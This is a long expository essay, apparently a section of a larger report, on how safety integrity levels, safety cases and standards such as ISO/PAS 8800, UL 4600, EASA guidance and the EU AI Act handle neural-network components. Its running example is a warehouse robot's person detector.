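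MC/DC has a less obvious problem, which is that a network has no detailed requirements from which to derive tests, and typically no branches to exercise. Testers using MC/DC derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code's logic the tests have exercised. Rushby explains that this makes the tests thorough, forces developers to write requirements as detailed as the code, and reveals code that no test based on the requirements can reach. A substitute that counted active artificial neurons might make testing more varied but would not provide the other two benefits.

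Developers also have measures designed for networks. In robust training, they add blurred, darkened or otherwise disturbed images so that the network learns to cope with them. Data coverage criteria require images for each listed combination of conditions, such as a crouching person in dim light. Out-of-distribution detectors flag images that differ from the training data, and runtime monitors check the network's behaviour while the machine is working. Neither TR 5469 nor AMLAS gives a figure for how many dangerous errors any of these measures prevents. Bloomfield and Rushby think much recent work has succeeded in making AI more reliable, but they don't count it as assurance, because assurance requires a justified limit on how often failures occur.

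The size of the effect matters because the robot's detector misses one person in 1,000, and SIL 2 allows fewer than one in ten million. If each measure halved the misses that remained after the previous one, the developers would need fourteen measures. Measures that prevent the same misses would achieve less. For example, robust training and extra night images might both help the detector find people in dim light but not people behind pallets.

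A measure's effect may also differ greatly between warehouses. Suppose a detector misses one person in 10,000 in bright light and one in 100 in dim light, and robust training halves the misses in dim light but doesn't change those in bright light. In a warehouse where 10% of encounters take place in dim light, total misses fall by 46%. Where only one encounter in 1,000 does, they fall by less than 5%. A committee that tested the measure in the first warehouse would greatly overestimate its benefit in the second.

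The committee would have to measure false alarms as well as missed people for out-of-distribution detectors. At ten images a second, a detector that wrongly flags one image in 1,000 produces 36 alarms an hour, although some may occur together. It also gives no warning when a person is missed in an image that looks ordinary.

Bansal and colleagues tested a conventional guard in a simulator and counted collisions, which comes closer to what a committee needs. The guard succeeded in all ten runs, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The guard also stopped needlessly for an obstacle in the next lane, which shows that a small change in the situation could make it less useful. The tests did not cover a different task, such as detecting people in a warehouse.

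Benchmarks are the most common source of numbers about AI safety, but few of them measure risk. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks, including many for language models. Of these, 166 relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of tests passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Five dealt with known problems of machine learning that safety tests usually leave out, such as conditions that differ from the training data.

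Yu and colleagues show that converting a score into a risk requires knowing how common each kind of request is. Claude 3 Haiku, an older language model, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so it failed about twice as often on hate or toxicity. Those requests were also more common in a collection of real conversations, which made the estimated number of unsafe answers about six times as high. A committee would have to make the same conversion for each kind of person a robot might meet, and then estimate how many of the misses would lead to an injury.

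### An experiment that could justify a graded table

The study McDermid proposed in 2014 would use reports of bugs, incidents and accidents to find out whether software built to higher levels contains fewer dangerous faults. Such reports cover far more hours of use than any test. However, companies are reluctant to release them and may not all record faults in the same way. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect and anonymize the data. The comparison would still be hard to interpret if companies gave their most critical software to their best engineers.

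A committee could run a controlled experiment more easily on neural networks than on ordinary software, because it could train the same network a hundred times with a measure and a hundred times without it. It would be impractical to ask a hundred companies to write the same flight controls. The experiment would show the effect of a single measure, but measures can overlap, so the committee would also have to test all the measures for a level together, with people carrying them out.

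Suppose the committee has drafted tables of measures for SIL 1 and SIL 2. It gives several dozen teams the same specification for a person detector and assigns each team one of the tables at random, so that the more careful teams don't all end up with the stricter one. An independent group then tests the detectors in warehouses that no team has seen. If the SIL 1 detectors miss about one person in 1,000 and the SIL 2 detectors one in 10,000, a test with 100,000 encounters would show about 100 misses for each SIL 1 detector and ten for each SIL 2 detector. The committee would repeat the experiment with other tasks, such as detecting obstacles on a railway or hands near a press. A similar ratio in every task would be good evidence that the grading carries over to learned systems.

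Showing that the detectors meet the SIL's failure limit takes much more testing. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of teams using the SIL 2 table will succeed, the committee needs 29 out of 29 teams to succeed, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For a function that acts at most once a year, each detector needs at least 299 failure-free trials, or 8,671 for all 29, which is feasible. The robot's 30 million encounters are harder to collect. All 29 detectors could process the same recordings, but the result would apply only to warehouses like the recorded ones. In both cases, the committee should plan longer tests, because even a good detector can easily fail the shortest one.

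The number of encounters needed soon becomes impractical at higher levels. At SIL 4, a function like the robot's stop would need three billion encounters per detector, yet *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at that level. A committee could realistically begin with SIL 1 and SIL 2 for functions that seldom act.

The experiment should also vary who checks the teams' work. Graydon and Holloway point out that developers may use better practices when they expect an outside audit, so the same methods could produce worse results under an internal one. They also note that a standard can work by discouraging incompetent companies or by giving assessors the power to reject bad products. For example, an engineer rejected the worst C-130J program before it could enter service. An experiment with capable volunteers would not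 measure these benefits, so a table that appeared to add little might still protect people from a company that would otherwise have tested almost nothing.

### The same gap in a safety argument

A developer who writes a safety argument may rely on the same untested measures. If the developer claims that robust training has made misses in dim light rare, a reviewer can ask for evidence, and no general study exists to provide it. But the developer needs to know only how one detector performs in one warehouse, and can test it there. This is easier than the committee's task, because the committee needs a result that holds for detectors nobody has built yet.

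This advantage disappears for failures too rare to appear in a test. If only one encounter in 20 million involves a wheelchair user, the developer has to rely on a general belief that varied training images help, just as the committee would. The developer must write this belief into the argument as an assumption, whereas a team that follows a table may never learn that the committee made it. Rushby thinks committees probably discuss such reasoning when they draft a standard but generally don't record it. He wants them to publish the purpose of each objective and, ideally, the whole argument that the objectives lead to safety. A committee that did this for a table of AI measures would have to disclose which effects it had measured and which it had only assumed.

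## Whether assessors can judge a safety argument reliably

Writing an assumption into a safety argument helps little unless someone notices when it is wrong. Approval by argument therefore depends on assessors who can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. Two assessors who read the same argument for the warehouse robot should also reach the same verdict, or approval will depend on which assessor the developer gets.

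### What the ExamAI workshop found

The ExamAI project discussed its proposal with people from industry, German accident insurers, and safety and standardization bodies. One worry that Adler and Klaes report is the lack of objective criteria for accepting an assurance case. A framework for self-driving vehicles from the British organisation Zenzic sets out how to assess a case but not when to accept it. Two assessors could therefore follow the rules and still disagree. One might accept the robot's 3.3 million recorded encounters, while another might refuse because they all took place in summer, when nobody wore a heavy coat.

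Trade secrets also make a safety argument harder to judge. A complete argument for the robot needs contributions from the camera's supplier, the robot's maker and the warehouse operator. The supplier can hide its part of the argument and disclose only what the camera guarantees and under which assumptions. But the robot's maker may know things about warehouses that the supplier doesn't, and it can't use that knowledge to find counterarguments to reasoning it hasn't seen.

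The work also needs people who understand both safety engineering and data science. Each field is short of staff, and people with long experience in both are extremely rare. Adler and Klaes concede that a checklist takes less reasoning and so can be faster and cheaper, although an argument lets developers focus on what contributes most to safety.

They address several of these worries with a generic argument that every developer adapts. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take this further in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* with a library of templates. They point out that two teams may both claim "robustness" but mean different things, which makes their safety cases impossible to compare. They also propose a "validator" that government bodies or accredited companies would use to check that a case is complete and consistent and that its evidence is authentic.

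Templates should make missing parts easier to spot and let less experienced assessors do more of the work. They help less when a part is present but wrong. In the weak version of the robot's argument, the developers had filled in all five claims, but they had tested the network on an office computer instead of the robot's own. A template could include an entry for tests on the final hardware, much like a row in a SIL table, but somebody would first have to think of adding it.

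### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case concerns the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) explained that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

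BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team worked on a safety case for the Nimrod fleet from April 2001 to March 2005, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. They were supposed to find and deal with the hazards that could destroy an aircraft, so that the ministry could claim the fleet was safe to fly. But BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the inquiry's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

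An assessor could have questioned the Nimrod safety case without rare expertise, just by counting the open hazards. The project also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. According to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the inquiry found that QinetiQ shared responsibility for the failure. An independent reviewer has fewer reasons to be lenient but may still fail to do the work.

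Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation explains in its assessment of the AP1000 reactor design that assessors can seldom examine a whole safety case, so they choose samples that are likely to reveal weaknesses. Assessors who read a random fifth of the argument would have an 80% chance of missing a flaw confined to one step. Targeted sampling should do better, provided assessors know where weaknesses usually lie, but they have less experience of this with neural networks.

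People draw opposite lessons from the accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments but do little to make the system safe. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the loss. Both readings are plausible. A careful safety case might well have saved the aircraft, but the duty to produce one did not make anybody careful. If somebody had thought to write a rule against exposed hot pipes near fuel lines, it would have removed the hazard without any safety argument.

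Monitoring claims in service offers some protection against bad reviews, because it can produce evidence against an argument that every reviewer accepted. This protection depends on choosing the right indicator. For the Nimrod, thirty years without such a fire would have seemed to confirm that the aircraft was safe, but a count of fuel leaks near hot pipes could have cast doubt on its safety much earlier.

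### Confirmation bias

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to read ambiguous evidence as support. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers this confirmation bias a serious flaw in safety cases. In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion prompted by a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) holds that it affects reviewers as much as authors and that most published safety cases she has seen were incorrect. The robot's developers might see 3.3 million encounters without a recorded miss as proof that the detector works. Someone who expected it to fail would ask how many people both the detector and the scanner had missed.

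Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, call confirmation bias a credible risk but add that most other safety activities have not been shown to work either. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

A required process only partly avoids the problem. Leveson argues that developers follow such a process and don't select what to show the regulator. But even if a table requires black-box testing, the testers still choose the images, and those who believe in their detector may choose easy ones. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a reply on the same mailing list, adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to aircraft certifiers and to regulators who require safety cases. According to the reply, good assessors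 approach both kinds of assessment in the same way, and IEC 61508 has a weakness of its own in the lax documentation requirements for its "proven in use" route.

Leveson also objects that regulators cannot be experts in every kind of argument a company might submit. One European regulator told Leveson that the systems in his industry had become too complex for officials to understand, so they accepted calculations of risk instead. He had no answer when Leveson asked how they could know whether the calculations were reasonable. Neural networks make this problem worse, because even their developers cannot explain in detail how they work.

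Safety cases also need many more officials than prescriptive rules do. Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson doubts that the United States would ever hire enough people to assess safety cases properly. But these figures don't show that prescriptive rules work well with so few inspectors. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 happened under the American system.

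A more direct remedy for confirmation bias is to require arguments against the claim. Assurance 2.0, a method for building assurance cases, calls such an argument a "defeater". In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) list searching for defeaters as one of four ways to assess a case, along with examining its logic, its probabilities and the remaining risks. For the robot, one defeater would be "the network in the test is not the network in the robot". The developers must refute it, correct the problem, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. A large project may collect more defeaters than its developers can investigate, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends ranking them by how badly they would damage the argument's logic, how likely they are to hold, and how much effort they would take to resolve.

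Developers who strongly believe in their product may still write only defeaters that they know how to refute. It would be safer to give the job to somebody who gains nothing from approval, or even to pay them for each serious defeater they find. This person would need access to the suppliers' reasoning and enough expertise to attack it, which brings back two of the worries raised at the workshop.

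### Putting a number on confidence

If assessors could calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, they could compare the result with a fixed threshold. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques for this calculation. In most of them, an analyst rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings step by step up to the top claim. Five use networks of conditional probabilities, six keep separate scores for belief and for uncertainty or disbelief, and one takes weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques.

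One of their examples is a system with 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, the developers have a formal proof that they have eliminated the hazard. The analyst rates each proof 0.8 for sufficiency, 0.1 for insufficiency and 0.1 for uncertainty. Now suppose that one proof turns out to be badly flawed, so the analyst changes its ratings to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The technique gives these scores for the claim that the developers have dealt with every hazard:

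| Version of the argument | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, all proofs good | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 21 hazards, one proof flawed | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| One proof flawed, 19 other hazards merged into one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

In the second row, the flawed proof loses 0.75 of its sufficiency, but the loss is spread over 21 hazards, so the overall score falls by only 0.036. An assessor who looked only at the score would still accept the argument. If the robot had 21 hazards and the flawed evidence concerned its person detector, good evidence about sharp edges and battery fires would hide the risk that the robot would not stop for people.

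The third row describes the same system with the same evidence, except that the analyst has listed 19 of the hazards as one. The score drops sharply and the argument fails. A developer could therefore turn a rejection into an approval by splitting hazards into smaller ones.

Other techniques went wrong in different ways. One calculated 90.0% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86.4% when the analyst was only 0.1% sure. Another rated a hazard list on whether the engineers worked independently, had records of attending the hazard workshops and had information on file about their competence, so two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence could score very highly.

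Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques to approve a critical system without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. A technique may usually work despite a counterexample, but its inventors would have to show this, and most had offered only a worked example.

### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) answer in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that the techniques fail because they apply numbers too early. In Assurance 2.0, assessors check that each claim follows from the claims and evidence below it, and they resolve the defeaters, before they calculate confidence. In the example with 21 hazards, assessors would reject the claim that rests on the flawed proof. The claims above it would lose their support, and the assessment would stop before anyone calculated a score.

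They have also given up their own earlier formulas for general use. One multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, and a more cautious one added up the doubts and subtracted the total from 100%. If the robot's developers were 95% confident in each of their five claims, these formulas would give 77% and 75%. With twenty claims at the same confidence, they would give 36% and zero, so a longer and more thorough argument would look much worse than a short one.

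The new method combines confidence in claims according to how the claims relate. If two kinds of evidence address the same concern, such as testing and code analysis, together they can raise confidence. If each claim covers a different part of the problem, the method takes an average. If the whole step depends on a condition, such as the list of hazards being complete, the method multiplies the result by the confidence in that condition. With 90% confidence that the listed hazards are under control and 85% that the list is complete, confidence in safety is 76.5%. If confidence in the list drops to 0.1%, confidence in safety drops to 0.09%, which is far more sensible than 86.4%.

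The average still hides a weak claim among many strong ones, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, and splitting claims can still change it. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but if the analyst splits the first into ten claims that each keep 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. However, a biased analyst might not lower the ratings after splitting the claim.

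Assurance 2.0 thus relies on assessors to notice the flawed proof. If they wrongly accept it, the later calculation probably won't correct the mistake. Stricter logic may also leave fewer people able to help. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that formal notation improves arguments and warns that it could reduce their audience. A warehouse manager who knows that visitors often cross the aisle may be the best person to refute an assumption, but would need to be able to read it.

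Bloomfield and Rushby would use the number to compare two arguments or to find the step where more evidence would help most, not to decide whether a system is safe. The evidence supports these modest uses better than it would support a threshold for approval.

### Uncertainty in arguments about neural networks

Assessors sometimes disagree because the subject itself is uncertain. Burton and Herd separate three things an assessor must believe at each step of an argument: the context is right, the evidence is valid, and the conclusion follows. They apply this to a network that recognizes pedestrians and a second program that flags unfamiliar images. An assessor may doubt the context because nobody can define exactly which images are unfamiliar. The evidence is weak because such images are rare, and the developers may not know whether they cause many of the network's errors. Tests with synthetic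 images and an analysis of past errors can reduce these doubts but not remove them.

An incomplete idea of what counts as a pedestrian is even harder to fix with more evidence. Burton and Herd suggest changing the task, for example by requiring the network to detect every obstacle. This would make the safety argument for the robot much easier to judge. But the robot would then stop for pallets too, which the developers chose a learned detector to avoid.

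Burton and Herd think a convincing argument may be possible if either the system or its task and surroundings are well understood. A network that does a simple, well-defined task could qualify even though nobody can explain its inner workings. Burton and Herd see no way to make a convincing argument with the methods available in 2023 if the surroundings, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. A person detector might therefore be acceptable in a closed warehouse but might not be in an open yard with cyclists and delivery vans.

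This gives assessors a reason to refuse an argument without finding a particular mistake in it. Assessors could still disagree about how uncertain a warehouse is, and Burton and Herd leave better measures of complexity to future research. In the meantime, they would start with tight restrictions on where a system may operate and relax them as evidence from use accumulates. The robot might first work for a year in one well-lit aisle closed to visitors. If new evidence contradicted the argument, the operator would restore the restrictions or withdraw the robot.

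### Judgement in choosing and checking a SIL

Levels also depend on judgement, beginning with the choice of SIL. In the earlier chemical vessel example, the shutdown needed SIL 2 because the analyst expected dangerous pressure once in ten years. Another analyst might expect it once in two years. The shutdown would then be allowed to fail on at most one demand in 2,500, which is SIL 3 and requires more rigorous development methods. Both estimates could be reasonable for a new plant with no operating history.

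Risk graphs have the same weakness. For the robot, analysts must decide whether a pedestrian would usually have time to step aside. One analyst may picture an alert employee, and another a visitor looking at a phone. If their answer changes the SIL by one level, it changes the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten. Assessors then must judge whether an alternative technique meets the intent of the standard and whether the team has applied each technique thoroughly enough.

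Even so, tables narrow the assessor's task, because a committee has already chosen the techniques. Assessors who use tables will therefore probably agree with each other more than assessors of safety arguments do, at least once the SIL is fixed.

Assessors can agree and still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported "medium" confidence would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Two assessors might both approve the robot's network because its developers had drawn block diagrams, which count as a semi-formal method, even though the diagrams don't show which people the network fails to detect.

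### Experiments on assessors

Cyra and Górski, who invented one of the twelve techniques, measured how consistently 31 Master's students judged arguments. They divided the students into three groups and gave each group a different kind of argument step. The students were given ratings for the premises and rated their confidence in the conclusions on a five-point scale. They later rated some of the same conclusions again, with the same premises. According to Graydon and Holloway, a student's two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step. A difference of one point could easily turn an acceptance into a request for more evidence.

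The technique's results differed from the students' ratings by 0.66 to 1.10 points, so it predicted a student's rating about as well as the student's other rating did. But Cyra and Górski set up and tested the technique on the same data. The students were also not professional assessors, and each group saw only about five short argument steps. The experiment measured whether each student's two ratings agreed, which is easier than agreeing with a colleague, and it did not test whether the students could find a mistake.

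We learn even less from surveys. When the inventors of another technique asked 21 safety experts whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, 13 agreed and eight were neutral. The experts had watched a presentation but had no results on which to base their answers.

Andrew Rae, who had looked with McDermid for evidence on goal-based rules, listed more useful questions in the discussion with Leveson: which mistakes reviewers find and which they overlook, whether an explicit argument helps or misleads them, and how much worse they perform if they are first told that the system is probably safe. Rae also suggested that opponents in the dispute should design the experiment together, so that neither side could dismiss the result.

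The robot could serve as the test case. Researchers would give one group of assessors its safety argument and another group a file showing compliance with a table of measures. Both documents would describe the same robot and contain the same hidden flaw, which is that the developers tested the wrong version of the network. Some assessors in each group would receive a version without the flaw, because otherwise an assessor who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other would find the flaw, the researchers would need about 40 assessors with flawed files in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Including the assessors who receive flawless files, the experiment would need well over 80 people. It would be difficult to recruit that many people who understand both safety engineering and neural networks, but a regulator that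 plans to approve such robots based on safety arguments will need people with this expertise anyway.

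## How standards and laws combine levels and arguments

Regulators and standards bodies have had to write rules for learned components without waiting for experiments on assessors. Most keep integrity levels for hardware and conventional software but ask for a safety argument about the trained network. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into legal risk classes, which are easy to mistake for integrity levels.

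### Cars: levels for the vehicle, an argument for the network

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event on risk parameters similar to those in IEC 61508. They use tables to convert these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL A to D), without calculating a failure rate. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, the level determines how rigorous the development and assurance work must be and how independent its checkers must be.

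In December 2024, ISO extended this system to AI with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). The specification leaves the hazard analysis, and with it the choice of ASIL, to the existing standards. ISO says that AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too fast, for the specification to set detailed requirements that would by themselves make the remaining risk acceptable. It concentrates instead on principles for a "project-specific assurance argument", which is close to what Adler and Klaes had proposed for machinery.

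Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, show how the work divides for an AI model that estimates how full a car's battery is:

| Part of the system | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| The vehicle function as a whole | ISO 26262 |
| Hardware, and a monitor without AI | ISO 26262 |
| Ordinary software that prepares the model's inputs | ISO 26262 |
| The trained model and the AI system that contains it | ISO/PAS 8800 |

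If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging the battery after it is full. In the worst case, the battery overheats and releases gas into the passenger compartment. The monitor reads the voltage and temperature and can block the model's output. Like the robot's scanner, it can meet the whole safety requirement on its own only if it can intervene for every type of failure the model might have.

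Skoglund and colleagues assigned each measure in ISO 26262's table for sensors to the monitor or the model, to find out what was left for the model. The model's share included failures in which the estimate sticks at a plausible value or starts to oscillate. Developers follow ISO/PAS 8800 for these failures and choose suitable tests, such as feeding the model disturbed sensor signals. The table was therefore still useful as a list of possible failures, even where its measures were not enough.

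Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, writes that developers must follow ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults". For the AI system, they must justify the technology they chose and argue that their combined measures are effective. If the network meets its requirements only in some conditions, they must tell the people designing the rest of the car, who can then restrict where the function operates.

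Hawkins applies the specification to the same stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues use to explain AMLAS. The example shows why an assessor still needs judgement. The developers require an equal number of images of every British road sign, but they have too few images of signs that warn of particular wild animals, so they merge these signs into one class and count the data as balanced. This is probably harmless, since drivers slow down in much the same way for any large animal. An assessor could accept the merger for that reason but should reject one that combines two speed limits, even though it would balance the data equally well.

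The specification is less useful for language models in cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument about delayed steering, a hazard if a model takes too long to respond. It concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models.

### From the risk of injury to a sensor's error rate

ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that somebody has already worked out how often the AI component may fail. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, find that the existing standards don't explain how to work this out for a self-driving car. Their paper describes the method used for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour while the driver looks elsewhere.

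ISO 26262 expects developers to fix every error they find, but a perception system will always miss some pedestrians. Simpler assistance systems avoid this problem because the driver is watching. A lane-keeping assistant needs a limit on its steering force, developed to ASIL D, because nobody could correct a violent swerve. But the driver can correct a gentle drift, so Werling and colleagues suggest that one such failure every 1,000 hours might be acceptable. When the driver isn't watching, safety depends much more on the car's own sensors.

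BMW therefore uses integrity levels to guide work on hardware and ordinary software, ISO/PAS 8800 to guide work on learned components, and statistics to judge the errors that remain. The overall criterion is that the system should injure fewer people per hour than human drivers do. For a sudden event, such as another car cutting in, the injury rate is

λ_injury = λ_event × p_late × p_collision × p_injury

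where λ_event is how often the event happens per hour, p_late is the probability that the system reacts too late, p_collision is the probability that a late reaction leads to a collision, and p_injury is the probability that a collision injures someone.

In an example with invented figures, Werling and colleagues put the rate of severe and fatal injuries with human drivers at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. Suppose the developers allow injuries from late reactions to cars cutting in to occur at 1% of that rate. If a car cuts in once every ten hours, half of all late reactions end in a collision, and one collision in 100 causes a severe injury, then the system can react too late to at most three in a million cut-ins.

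Showing this by driving would take about a million such events without a late reaction, so BMW's method combines evidence about the parts. In another example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Werling and colleagues calculate that testing the system only as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate.

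The hundredfold reduction depends on the sensors failing independently, which they assume only for a first analysis. Like the robot's camera and scanner, the car's sensors may miss the same people. If two of them both missed one pedestrian in 10,000, the vote would fail about ten times as often as calculated. In the full method, they look for shared influences such as the weather, simulate their combined effect, and monitor the cars in service. If conditions on a stretch of road differ from the model, BMW can temporarily switch the system off there.

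In this framework, the ASIL determines how carefully teams must build the hardware and software, while the statistical analysis has to show that the car is safe enough. The approval authority still has to judge whether the model behind the analysis resembles real traffic.

### UL 4600 and a project for numerical indicators

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, relies more fully on argument. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including its learned parts and its maintenance, with safety performance indicators to test the claims in service. The standard contains long lists of prompts, which are topics and pitfalls the safety case should cover. These range from mandatory to recommended, but the grading doesn't change with a product's integrity level. Developers can use ISO 26262 to produce some of the evidence for the safety case.

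UL 4600 sets no numerical pass mark for safety and prescribes no particular technology. An assessor independent of the developers examines the safety case and has to judge whether each answer to the standard's prompts is good enough.

A planned international standard on AI safety in cars is meant to supply numbers. In September 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CRI reported that China's standards authority had approved its launch. Experts from China and the United States lead the project jointly, with specialists from Germany, France, Japan and other countries taking part, according to 王 (2026), in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*. Li Bo, a lead researcher at China's automotive standards institute, wants the standard to turn general principles into quantitative indicators. Li gave a failure rate of at most one incident per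 10,000 operating hours as a central figure for automated driving. Developers would then divide this rate among AI subsystems and driving scenarios, the step Werling and colleagues find missing from the present standards.

One incident per 10,000 hours is 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the highest failure rate that SIL 1 allows for a function in frequent use. Whether this target is too lax depends on what counts as an incident. It could be reasonable if most incidents were unnecessary stops, but if every incident caused a severe injury, the cars would be more than 600 times as dangerous as the human drivers in BMW's example.

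The figure would at least be practical to test. A fleet would need to drive about 30,000 hours without an incident to support it at 95% confidence, which would take 100 cars a month at ten hours a day. Dividing the rate among subsystems is harder. Splitting it equally among ten would give each a limit of 10⁻⁵ an hour, but that makes little sense if one subsystem only reads speed signs and another detects pedestrians. The developers will have to justify each share, so even this numerical approach will need an argument.

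### Aviation: objectives that grow with the assurance level

European aviation guidance grades both the AI's role and the consequences of its failure. A concept paper by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers machine learning at two "AI levels". Level 1 AI assists a person, and Level 2 AI works with a person as part of a team. These levels describe the AI's role, so they are closer to the usage levels in TR 5469 than to SILs.

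A separate assurance level reflects how much harm a failure could do. Together, the AI level and the assurance level determine which objectives developers have to meet, including those for the training data, the learning process and verification. More objectives apply at more critical levels, and people outside the development team have to check some of the results. In its early guidance, EASA expected to restrict learned components at the most critical levels until engineers had more experience with them.

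The network in Pai's warning system for taxiing aircraft, for example, would probably count as Level 1 if it only alerts pilots who are also looking out for no-entry signs, because it would be assisting them. If the same network could stop the aircraft by itself, a failure might have worse consequences, and its developers could have to meet more objectives even though they hadn't changed the network.

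The concept paper also contains objectives for mitigating risk, which matter when developers can't fully explain or verify what the AI has learned. Developers might add a conventional monitor, for example. In a 2026 account of its approach, EASA insists that AI must not lower safety expectations and says the main themes of its framework are most useful together, "rather than as separate checklists". Besides completing the list of objectives, an applicant therefore has to explain why the evidence, taken together, is enough, and the aviation authority judges that explanation.

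This guidance is on its way into law. EASA responded to the AI Act with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build the general specifications into the rules for each area of aviation.

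Industry is writing a companion standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of the engineering association SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE has worked on the subject since 2019. As in DO-178B, an assurance level determines the development objectives. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August 2025. In slides from the same month, SAE International (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

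Setting objectives by level will give developers and authorities a common starting point. But nobody knows how much rarer an additional objective makes failures, so Rushby's question about DO-178B applies here too.

### The AI Act: one class, one set of duties

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and sets extensive requirements for others, which it classes as high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose on the Act's list, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under European law. A network that keeps a lift's doors open while someone is in the doorway would be an example of the second kind.

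The providers of both systems have the same basic duties. They must manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, keep logs, inform users, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. A SIL works quite differently:

| | High-risk class in the AI Act | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| What people classify | A use of an AI system | A safety function |
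| Basis for the classification | Lists of uses and products in the law | The size of the risk that the function must reduce |
| Consequence | The same basic duties throughout the class | A failure limit and measures that become stricter with each level |
| Effect of making an accident less harmful | Normally none | The level may fall |

The last row matters in practice. When the warehouse robot's developers added a bumper and reduced its speed, the required level fell from SIL 2 to SIL 1. A similar improvement to a lift door wouldn't change the legal class of the network that monitors it. Knowing the legal class also isn't enough to infer a SIL. For example, ranking job applicants can do serious harm, but there is no hazardous event for a safety function to prevent, so a SIL would be meaningless.

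The EU AI Act sets no failure rate for high-risk systems. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable. Technical documentation must show that the system complies. The Act doesn't require an assurance case, but a provider who has to explain why a certain miss rate is appropriate will need most of the same reasoning.

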